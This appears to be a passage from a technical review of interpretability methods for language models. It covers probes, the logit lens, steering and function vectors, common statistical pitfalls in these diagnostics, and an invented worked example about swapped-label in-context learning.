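| Training step | Errors | Correct word | Probe's word | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
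| 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |

At step 1,000, even steering toward the correct target hardly helped. By step 8,000, this was nearly as effective as it would ever be, but steering toward the probe's target still corrected few errors. In a similar test at that checkpoint, probe-guided steering lowered accuracy over all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8% because it also made some correct answers wrong.

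Ravulapalli and Chadha say that these totals cannot distinguish better probe targets from a stronger response to steering by the model. However, the totals can be used to calculate a minimum for how often the probe was wrong, though the paper doesn't do this. When the probe reads the correct word, the two interventions are identical, so if the correct target repairs an error and the probe's target doesn't, the probe must have been wrong. At step 8,000 there were at least 239 − 56 = 183 such errors, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of all errors at that step. By the end of training, the minimum had fallen to 67 errors, or 25%.

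Results on another set of prompts support the same conclusion. The probe was right on 74 of 321 errors (23%) at step 8,000 and on 225 of 272 (83%) at the end of training. Better targets therefore probably explain most of the later gain.

The cause of the errors is still unknown. In the original study, Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to small changes along the binding direction, and found that the response was no weaker on wrong answers than on correct ones. So insensitivity to that direction in the later layers doesn't seem to cause the errors.

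### Steering without decoding

At step 8,000, steering could bring Pythia 1.4B to the right word on most of its errors, even though the probe could seldom decode that word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar pattern for function vectors. The study covers 12 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and past tense, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

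Nadaf computed each function vector by averaging the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with five demonstrations each, then subtracting the average for the same 15 inputs without demonstrations. Nadaf multiplied the vector by a factor from 0.5 to 5 and added it to the model's activations on prompts without demonstrations. Each task had eight phrasings, each with its own vector.

Nadaf then classified each of the 72 combinations of task and model by whether steering and decoding succeeded. Steering succeeds if its average accuracy over the phrasings exceeds 10%. Decoding succeeds if, at the best layer, the logit lens ranks the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of prompts without demonstrations or steering. The figures in parentheses come from a recount of the paper's tables.

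| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 (53) | 3 (8) |
| Logit lens fails | 10 (9) | 1 (2) |

Nadaf expected many tasks in the upper right, where the answer is decodable but steering fails, but found more in the lower left. The recount differs because the reported counts match the accuracy for the best phrasing, not the average that the rule specifies. In the Llama base model, for example, when the task was to name a word's category, steering reached 40% accuracy with the best phrasing but averaged 8.5% across phrasings.

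With the averages, the two off-diagonal cells contain 9 and 8 combinations, so the imbalance nearly disappears. The balance is hard to judge either way, because three of the eight combinations involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase. For those, the lens only has to pick between two polarities, and a 10% threshold is far too lenient for that.

### What the logit lens was looking for

The most striking case is naming capitals in the Llama base model. With the best phrasing, steering reached 88%, while the logit lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer. But the lens read hidden states from unsteered prompts, on which this model names the capital only 8% of the time. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so a low score there mostly shows that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer.

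A function vector can make the model look up the capital, so the answer need not already be in the hidden state. Nadaf likewise interprets the vectors as instructions rather than answers. When the unembedding was applied to the vectors themselves, on average less than 4% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task.

The result after steering is more puzzling. Even in layers after layer 4, where the vector was added, the capital was among the lens's top ten tokens on at most 7.8% of prompts. If that includes the last layer, the 7.8% and the 88% cannot refer to the same token. A likely explanation is that Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but used the lens only on the next token. An answer that began with "the city of" could then count as correct even though the capital was missing from the lens's top ten.

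This scoring is even more generous when the task is to give a word's first letter, because a reply that repeats "apple" contains an "a". The largest gap in the paper, 96% for steering versus 4.7% for the lens, comes from this task. Scoring both methods on the same token would show how many of the ten cases remain.

Nadaf made two further checks of the lens. The first used a simple version of the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's hidden states before applying the unembedding:

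$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell) \odot h + b_\ell$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, so the correction can rescale and shift coordinates but not mix them. It closed only one of 14 gaps, and those 14 don't match the ten in the main table. Training fitted the corrected state to the final state for the same prompt without steering, so even a perfect correction could recover only the unsteered model's output.

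The second check used a nonlinear probe, a two-layer network tested on held-out inputs. The probe succeeded if the correct token was in its top ten at least 10% of the time and it beat an identical network trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. This closed five of the ten gaps. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the probe reached 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for the shuffled control and 8.1% for the logit lens.

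The control was necessary for the task of naming the colours of objects. The probe scored at least 82% on it in every model, but so did the control, because there are only a few colours to choose from.

Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. That is weak evidence that the information was absent, because the nonlinear probe was sometimes much worse than the logit lens. On past tense in the Llama base model, the probe scored 5.6% and the lens 67.8%. Nearly every verb has its own past form, so most of the test answers never appeared among the probe's training labels.

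### Why cosine similarity says little about transfer

Nadaf also tested whether a vector from one phrasing of a task works on another. Eight phrasings give 56 ordered pairs, or 4,032 across 12 tasks and six models. The cosine similarity between the two phrasings' vectors barely predicted accuracy on the new phrasing, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.13 depending on the model. It explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variance in accuracy beyond what the task already explained.

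An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the later layers respond only to a vector's horizontal component.

| Vectors | Cosine | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.96 | Only the first has one |
| (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) | −0.83 | The same for both |

The cosine weights every direction equally, while the later layers may respond to only a few. It also doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or measure whether either vector works, since two useless vectors can point the same way. A vector's accuracy on its own phrasing predicted its accuracy on other phrasings much better than the cosine did, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93.

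### When the logit lens does predict steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a result that seems opposite to Nadaf's. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two classes of answer, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted the effect of steering with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

But Billa's vectors do a different job from Nadaf's. Each of Billa's is the average hidden state for prompts with one particular answer minus the average for prompts with other answers, and it succeeds by making that answer more probable. The unembedding is a natural way to test a vector that makes a token more probable, but less so for one that starts an operation. Accordingly, Billa's vectors for factual tasks worked only in late layers, around layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, while Nadaf's often worked best in early layers, which leaves many later layers to carry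 out the operation.

Billa's prediction also fails when the tasks are more varied. Across five families of tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

### Whether a steering vector follows the model's own route

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example in which the model does compute from an edited state. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the model's hidden activations to change one bit of that state, without changing the written text.

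If the model computes from the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state and write the result. It did this 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result to match, which a vector that only pushed towards a fixed answer could not do.

They then asked whether function vectors, built here from selected attention-head outputs, recreate a state that the model produces naturally. They tested two settings where steering worked well, past tense in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. Each test started from a prompt whose demonstrations had shuffled outputs. For reference, they replaced the last token's hidden state, at the chosen layer and every later one, with the states from a prompt with correctly paired demonstrations,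 and measured how much the correct answer's lead increased.

Replacing the state at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of that gain. A function vector scaled to the size of the natural difference was similarly ineffective. The vectors that worked were 77 times that size in the Qwen model, where they produced 54% of the gain, and 26 times that size in the Llama model, where they produced 82%. Steering therefore worked by changing the state far more than the demonstrations normally do at that layer.

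This may not hold elsewhere in the model. Shih and colleagues intervened at layers 7 and 8, whereas Hendel's task vectors, which are natural hidden states at their normal size, often work when inserted near the middle. It would be useful to add Shih and colleagues' comparison to the binding experiments, where the added vector is half as long as the whole hidden state.

Probes raise a similar problem, because a probe may rely on features the model does not use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features. Removing features important for both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features important only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random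 ones changed 1%.

Information can also influence the scores without deciding the answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes a case in models that label the emotion in a recording. The researchers replaced decodable emotion information that lay outside the directions the output reads. In one condition, replacing it in the middle layers shifted the scores towards the new emotion but rarely changed the answer.

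A probe may be detecting a different event from the one the researcher intends to study. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines answers that can be decoded while a model is still writing out its reasoning. Its main steering test failed a validity check set in advance, so the paper draws no causal conclusion from it. In a later exploratory test, an intervention greatly changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

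### How far others have confirmed the results

Most of these studies are 2026 preprints by one to three authors. Nadaf and Billa each worked alone, and both binding studies come from the same small company. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that some of the data and code for their training results are not yet public.

A study by Karim and colleagues comes closest to outside confirmation. According to Ravulapalli and Chadha, it also found a gap between a model's internal information about bindings and its answers, and used the known correct answer to repair errors. Steering has been less successful on other tasks. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite work by Dip Roy's group on hallucinations and by Sanjay Basu's group on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors that steering failed to correct. Those studies used different tasks, layers and kinds of vector, so it isn't clear which difference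 explains the weaker results.

None of the binding experiments takes prompts the model answers correctly and removes the information that the probe reads. If the model normally uses that information, removing it should cause binding errors. If the answers remain correct, the model probably produces them some other way.

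## What does each diagnostic miss, and how can several be combined?

A linear probe can detect information that a model never uses, and a steering vector can change an answer through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering. The other diagnostics also miss things. In the table, "normal" means the value we expect from a model that does the task well.

| Diagnostic | What it measures | A failure that leaves it normal | A harmless change that makes it abnormal | Test to pair with it |
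|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signature | Whether a prompt's hidden states vary mainly along the same directions as those of training prompts | A false demonstration changes the prediction, but the states stay in the usual plane | Two nearly equal singular values swap order | Principal angles, then restoring the usual directions in an earlier layer |
| Manifold capacity | How easily a flat boundary keeps a whole class on one side | The classes are far apart, but along a direction the output ignores | The states spread out in a direction irrelevant to the answer | A probe tested on new prompts |
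| Separability | How many queries a linear boundary can classify correctly | The model has the two labels the wrong way round | Only a curved boundary divides the classes, but later layers can use it | Signed alignment, and a nonlinear probe with a shuffled-label control |
| Alignment | How well the label direction separates the classes | A third token outscores both labels | The classes lie along another direction until a later layer converts it | Scoring only the permitted labels, then patching the state into another run |
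| Dirichlet energy | How close together neighbouring items' states are | The map is accurate, but no later layer uses it | Averages over fewer occurrences are noisier | Distance correlation, then erasing the map |
| Linear probe | Whether a linear decoder can recover a property | The property is decodable but has no effect on the answer | New wording moves the property to another direction | Removing the direction, with random directions as a control |
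| Logit lens | Which tokens the unembedding would favour at a given layer | The right label leads at the chosen layer, and later heads override it | An early layer stores the answer in a form that later layers convert | Reading every layer, then patching |
| Attention pattern | Which tokens a head reads from | The head reads the right demonstration, but that demonstration has a false label | Attention moves to a separator token that holds the same information | The head's effect on the label scores, then ablation |
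| Steering | Whether an added vector changes the answer | The vector supplies a rule that the model failed to infer | The researcher adds the vector too late, or at too few positions | Other layers and positions, and control vectors of the same length |

The last row is a common source of false negatives. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) inserted hidden states into a two-layer transformer that writes a rationale before its answer. In the versions trained to keep the two consistent, states inserted after the first layer determined 73% to 89% of the answers, but states inserted after the second determined none, because no layer remained to carry the change to the answer. Token position also matters. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that changing one token position was not enough to redirect in-context learning, though Hendel's task vectors do work from a single position.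 A failed steering test is weak evidence until researchers have tried other layers and positions.

A model can also succeed on an unfamiliar task. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a linear-attention layer trained on tasks from two subspaces can solve tasks at any angle between them, given a long enough prompt. The paper doesn't measure the spectral signature, but a test that flags unfamiliar directions could easily flag these prompts.

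Comparisons between directions need a chance baseline, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has, on average, only $r/d$ of its squared length inside a given $r$-dimensional subspace. Yan and colleagues put this at about 0.016 for two dimensions out of 128, and compared their models with random subspaces for this reason. A small overlap can still be informative. In their small transformers, the statistics of a new task predicted the part of the hidden state along the familiar task vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for random directions outside that subspace.

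### Format, repetition and position

A diagnostic can give a strong result because of something the researcher did not intend to measure. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside in-context learning. The researchers tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently, using 250 questions of each kind, but they took each kind from a different dataset.

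At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and the hidden states for the three kinds barely overlapped. But a probe for the dataset necessarily scored 100% too, because the two labels were identical. The researchers then used regression to remove everything that the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict about the hidden states. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the whole separation.

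That conclusion is too strong, because the subtraction would also have removed a real difference. Suppose that deductive questions have hidden states at 9 and 11 along some direction, and inductive questions at −9 and −11. Predicting the state from the dataset gives the averages, 10 and −10. Subtracting them leaves −1 and 1 for both kinds, whether the original difference came from format or from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal. Their experiment shows that perfect probe accuracy was not evidence of distinct reasoning modes, but the model may still have them.

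Their causal test found no functional role for the separation, but it used at most 15 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Steering from one kind's average towards another's corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions (p = 0.286). A better design would keep the questions and the template fixed and change only the property of interest.

Repetition causes a similar problem for representational straightening, which measures how directly the hidden state moves from one token to the next. If $v_k$ is the change in the hidden state between tokens $k$ and $k+1$, the curvature there is the angle

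$$c_k = \arccos \frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert \, \lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}$$

States at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ give an angle of 0 degrees, and states at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ give 90 degrees. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average at a later one. The idea is that a straighter path makes the next state easier to predict.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured it in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. In some families of tasks, it does not track performance.

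| Task | What happened to straightening |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Much greater than for the same tokens in random order |
| Random walks on a grid of words | Rose with context, as did the model's preference for valid neighbours (r = 0.87) |
| Few-shot tasks, such as country to capital | Rose at the repeated "A:" marker but showed no consistent trend in the answers |
| Riddles with eight worked examples | Rose in the list of options but fell in the answer |

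In the few-shot tasks, average straightness over the whole prompt could rise just because the template repeats, even if the model learned nothing about the task. Hosseini and colleagues found that more demonstrations don't consistently straighten the answers. But they analysed only the few-shot prompts that the model answered correctly, so their result can't show whether right and wrong answers differ in straightness.

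The correlation for the grid is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to rest on five averages, one for each context length, and any two quantities that grow with context will correlate. For example, a quantity that rises in equal steps across the five lengths has a correlation of 0.71 with one that rises only at the last. Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the geometry, so it is unknown whether straightening helps the model predict.

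A probe may also do no better than a guess based on position. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that write long solutions to mathematics problems. In some wrong solutions, the model could still reach the right answer until one step, after which almost every continuation failed. The researchers located this step by sampling continuations, then trained probes to find it from the hidden states.

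Their baseline uses only the number of steps, $L$, and predicts

$$t = \operatorname{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is one number fitted on other problems. If $f = 0.7$, the prediction for a solution with 21 steps is step 14. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this rule came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of cases, and the main probe managed 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs.

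Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training scheme, so the hidden states probably contain some information beyond length. Errors in the sampled labels may have obscured more of it, and many of the recorded hidden states came from earlier tokens than the researchers intended. Still, without the baseline, 46.3% would have looked like a success. A probe for finding the false demonstration in a prompt likewise needs to be compared with a rule that always picks the most influential position.

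### Pooling, selection and averaging

Three statistical errors can affect every diagnostic in the table. One is pooling conditions that differ in difficulty. For example, a researcher might pool measurements of how well the classes separate from three models that each do an easy task and a hard one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task: separation, accuracy | 5, 90% | 6, 85% | 7, 80% |
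| Hard task: separation, accuracy | 1, 60% | 2, 55% | 3, 50% |

Within each task, the models with better separation are less accurate, with a correlation of −1, but across all six results the correlation is 0.79. Pooling the tasks can also create a correlation when separation doesn't predict accuracy within either one. If every model scored 85% on the easy task and 55% on the hard one, the pooled correlation would be 0.93.

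Nadaf describes an earlier study of an 8-billion-parameter model that found a correlation of −0.572 between the similarity of two function vectors and how well one transferred to the other's prompts. The study pooled three tasks, and steering hardly worked on two of them. The correlation disappeared within the individual tasks. In one of the models Nadaf tested, the instruction-tuned Mistral, the pooled correlation was negative even though the average correlation within tasks was positive, at 0.139.

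The second error is choosing the best layer on the test data. Suppose a probe has learned nothing, so it gets each of 100 two-class test prompts right with probability 1/2. At a single layer, it has about a 3% chance of reaching at least 60% accuracy. If the researcher tries 32 layers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that accuracy is about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real risk is lower, but trying several steering strengths at every layer increases it. Nadaf's steering accuracies are the best over all layers and at least eight strengths, so they are probably somewhat too high.

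The usual solution is to choose the layer on separate prompts. Subhnil and colleagues went further and chose it using a different label, whether the final answer was right, instead of the step they wanted to find. *StateSwap* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, chose the layers for its interventions by how well they separated the classes, not by how much the interventions improved performance. It also randomly reassigned the labels ten times, and separability was consistently low. When a researcher reports the result from the best layer, the random baseline should also use the best layer for each reassignment.

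Testing a probe on new prompts isn't enough if they overlap with its training data. Subhnil and colleagues compared how often a probe for correctness missed two kinds of error in the smaller model. After controls, the miss rates differed by 3.7 points when the test problems were new. When the team split the data by solution instead, nearly every test solution shared a problem with the training set, and the difference grew to 8.5 points.

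The third error is averaging over prompts on which the model fails for different reasons. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers to two-class questions. In 50 of them, the hidden state contains no information about the right label, so a probe is 50% accurate. In the other 50, the right label is perfectly decodable but the model doesn't use it, so the probe is 100% accurate. The probe's average accuracy is 75%, but it could also be 75% for a model with a weak signal on all 100 prompts.

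Subhnil and colleagues used the label "wrong" for three kinds of failure. The table shows how often a probe trained to detect wrong answers missed each kind in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Kind of failure | Share the probe missed |
|---|---|
| Almost no attempt succeeds, even from the start | 80% |
| One step makes the solution unrecoverable | 81% |
| The right answer stays within reach throughout | 47% |

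A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked the last two kinds in the opposite order. An overall error rate would have hidden these differences. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a general remedy for intermediate scores, which is to sort the inputs into those where the explanation holds and those where it does not. It applied this to an internal feature that had passed only about 78% of its intervention tests and found that the failures followed a pattern the original explanation had left out.

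### A worked case: 55% with swapped labels

This example and its numbers are invented. A 32-layer language model reads 16 film reviews with swapped labels, so positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". It then has to label a new review by the same rule. It gets 55% right on 1,000 balanced queries, which is poor, though guessing would rarely do that well on so many queries.

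The model almost always outputs one of the two labels, so its difficulty is not in finding the permitted answers. Five accounts remain:

- It cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones well enough.
- Its training or architecture prevents it from applying a swapped rule.
- It does not infer the swap from the demonstrations.
- It infers the swap, but the result lies along a direction that the unembedding does not read.
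- It infers the swap, but the familiar meanings of the labels outweigh it.

**Usual labels.** The model scores 94% on the same reviews with the usual labels. It can evidently distinguish the classes, which rules out the first account. But it could label these reviews without any demonstrations, so the score is weak evidence about whether it learns from them, and the other four accounts remain possible.

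To test whether the model can apply a swapped rule, the researchers remove the demonstrations and tell it to answer "negative" for positive reviews and "positive" for negative ones. It scores 91%, so it can apply the rule. This eliminates the second account. The model may handle a written rule differently from one it infers, so the three remaining accounts all concern the demonstrations.

**More demonstrations.** Accuracy on the swapped task rises to 76% with 64 demonstrations instead of 16, so the model can learn the swap if it sees enough examples. All three accounts remain possible, because more demonstrations could help the model infer the rule, express it, or override the familiar meanings.

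Before looking inside the model, the researchers break down its 55% accuracy by how strongly worded the reviews are, using ratings collected in advance. The model gets 88% of the mild reviews right but only 22% of the strongly worded ones. It does far worse than guessing on the strongly worded reviews, so it must usually be giving them the familiar label. This favours the fifth account, but a model that failed to infer the swap would also give familiar labels, so all three accounts remain possible. The researchers then concentrate on the strongly worded reviews.

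**Separability.** A probe trained only on swapped prompts would have the same flaw as the reasoning-mode probe. In those prompts, "negative" is correct exactly when the review is positive, so the probe could predict the correct label from sentiment alone. The researchers therefore mix swapped prompts with prompts that have the usual labels, using the same reviews in both, so that the correct label depends on the demonstrations as well as the review.

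They choose layer 20 using separate prompts. On new, strongly worded reviews with swapped labels, the probe gets 84% right. A probe trained on shuffled labels gets at most 53% at any layer. The model must have inferred the swap and combined it with the review on most of these prompts, so the third account cannot explain most of the errors, but the fourth and fifth still could.

**Alignment** is the gap between the class averages along the label direction, measured in standard deviations and counted as positive if it favours the swapped rule. For strongly worded reviews, the gap is +1.2 after layer 24 but −1.5 after layer 32. For mild reviews, it is +2.4 after layer 32. The unembedding would therefore have favoured the right label for strongly worded reviews if applied after layer 24, which eliminates the fourth account. Something in the last eight layers reverses the answer. Only the fifth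 account remains, but so far the evidence for it is correlational.

**Head ablation.** Using separate prompts, the researchers find the six attention heads in those layers that most strongly promote the familiar label, then replace each head's output with its average over all prompts. This raises accuracy on the strongly worded reviews from 22% to 58%, while replacing six random heads from the same layers leaves it between 20% and 24%. With the usual labels, the model still scores 91% without the selected heads, so it can still classify sentiment.

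The fifth account has not been ruled out, and the six heads are clearly part of the cause. But 58% accuracy is not far above guessing, so removing the heads may mostly have stopped the model from giving the wrong answer without making it give the right one.

**Causal repair.** The researchers next try to strengthen the rule the model has inferred. They take the average hidden state at layer 20 with 64 swapped demonstrations and subtract the average with 16. Both averages come from other reviews, half positive and half negative. They add the difference, without scaling it up, to the last token's hidden state in the original prompts. The vector is the same for every review, so it can't supply the answer to any particular one.

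| Vector added | Strongly worded reviews | Mild reviews | Usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 88% | 94% |
| Difference between 64 and 16 demonstrations | 74% | 90% | 93% |
| 99 random vectors of the same length | 17% to 28% | 85% to 90% | 92% to 95% |
| Difference between two sets of 16 demonstrations, scaled to the same length | 24% | 88% | 94% |

None of the 99 random vectors does as well as the real one on the strongly worded reviews, which gives a p-value of $1/100$. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value would have been $1/21$, or about 0.048.

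The last row is a stricter control than a random vector. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average less than 2% of its squared length in any given 73-dimensional subspace, so later layers may barely respond to it. A difference between two sets of real prompts is more likely to lie along directions that those layers use.

The vector seems to make the model rely more on whatever rule the demonstrations follow. If it simply reversed every answer, the score with the usual labels would have collapsed, and it did not. The vector also cuts the six heads' preference for the familiar label by about 70%, which connects the repair to the ablation.

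Accuracy on the strongly worded reviews rose by 52 points out of a possible 78. The fifth account, in which the model infers the swap but late heads give more weight to the labels' familiar meanings, therefore has good causal support for about two-thirds of those errors. The remaining third could have other causes, including a failure to infer the swap on those prompts, where the probe may also be wrong. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the internal measurements on those prompts alone.

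Different results at each stage would have pointed elsewhere:

| Stage | Different result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | 60% | The model distinguishes the classes poorly |
| Rule stated outright | 57% | The model has trouble applying the swapped rule |
| More demonstrations | Still 55% with 64 | A limit from training or architecture, or a rule that the model cannot infer from examples |
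| Separability | Linear and nonlinear probes near 50% at every layer | The model probably has not inferred the swap |
| Alignment | Close to zero at every layer, although the probe gets 84% | The answer lies along a direction that the unembedding does not read |
| Head ablation | Random heads raise accuracy just as much | The effect is not specific to the selected heads |
| Causal repair | Control vectors work equally well | The gain comes from disturbing the model, not from strengthening the rule |
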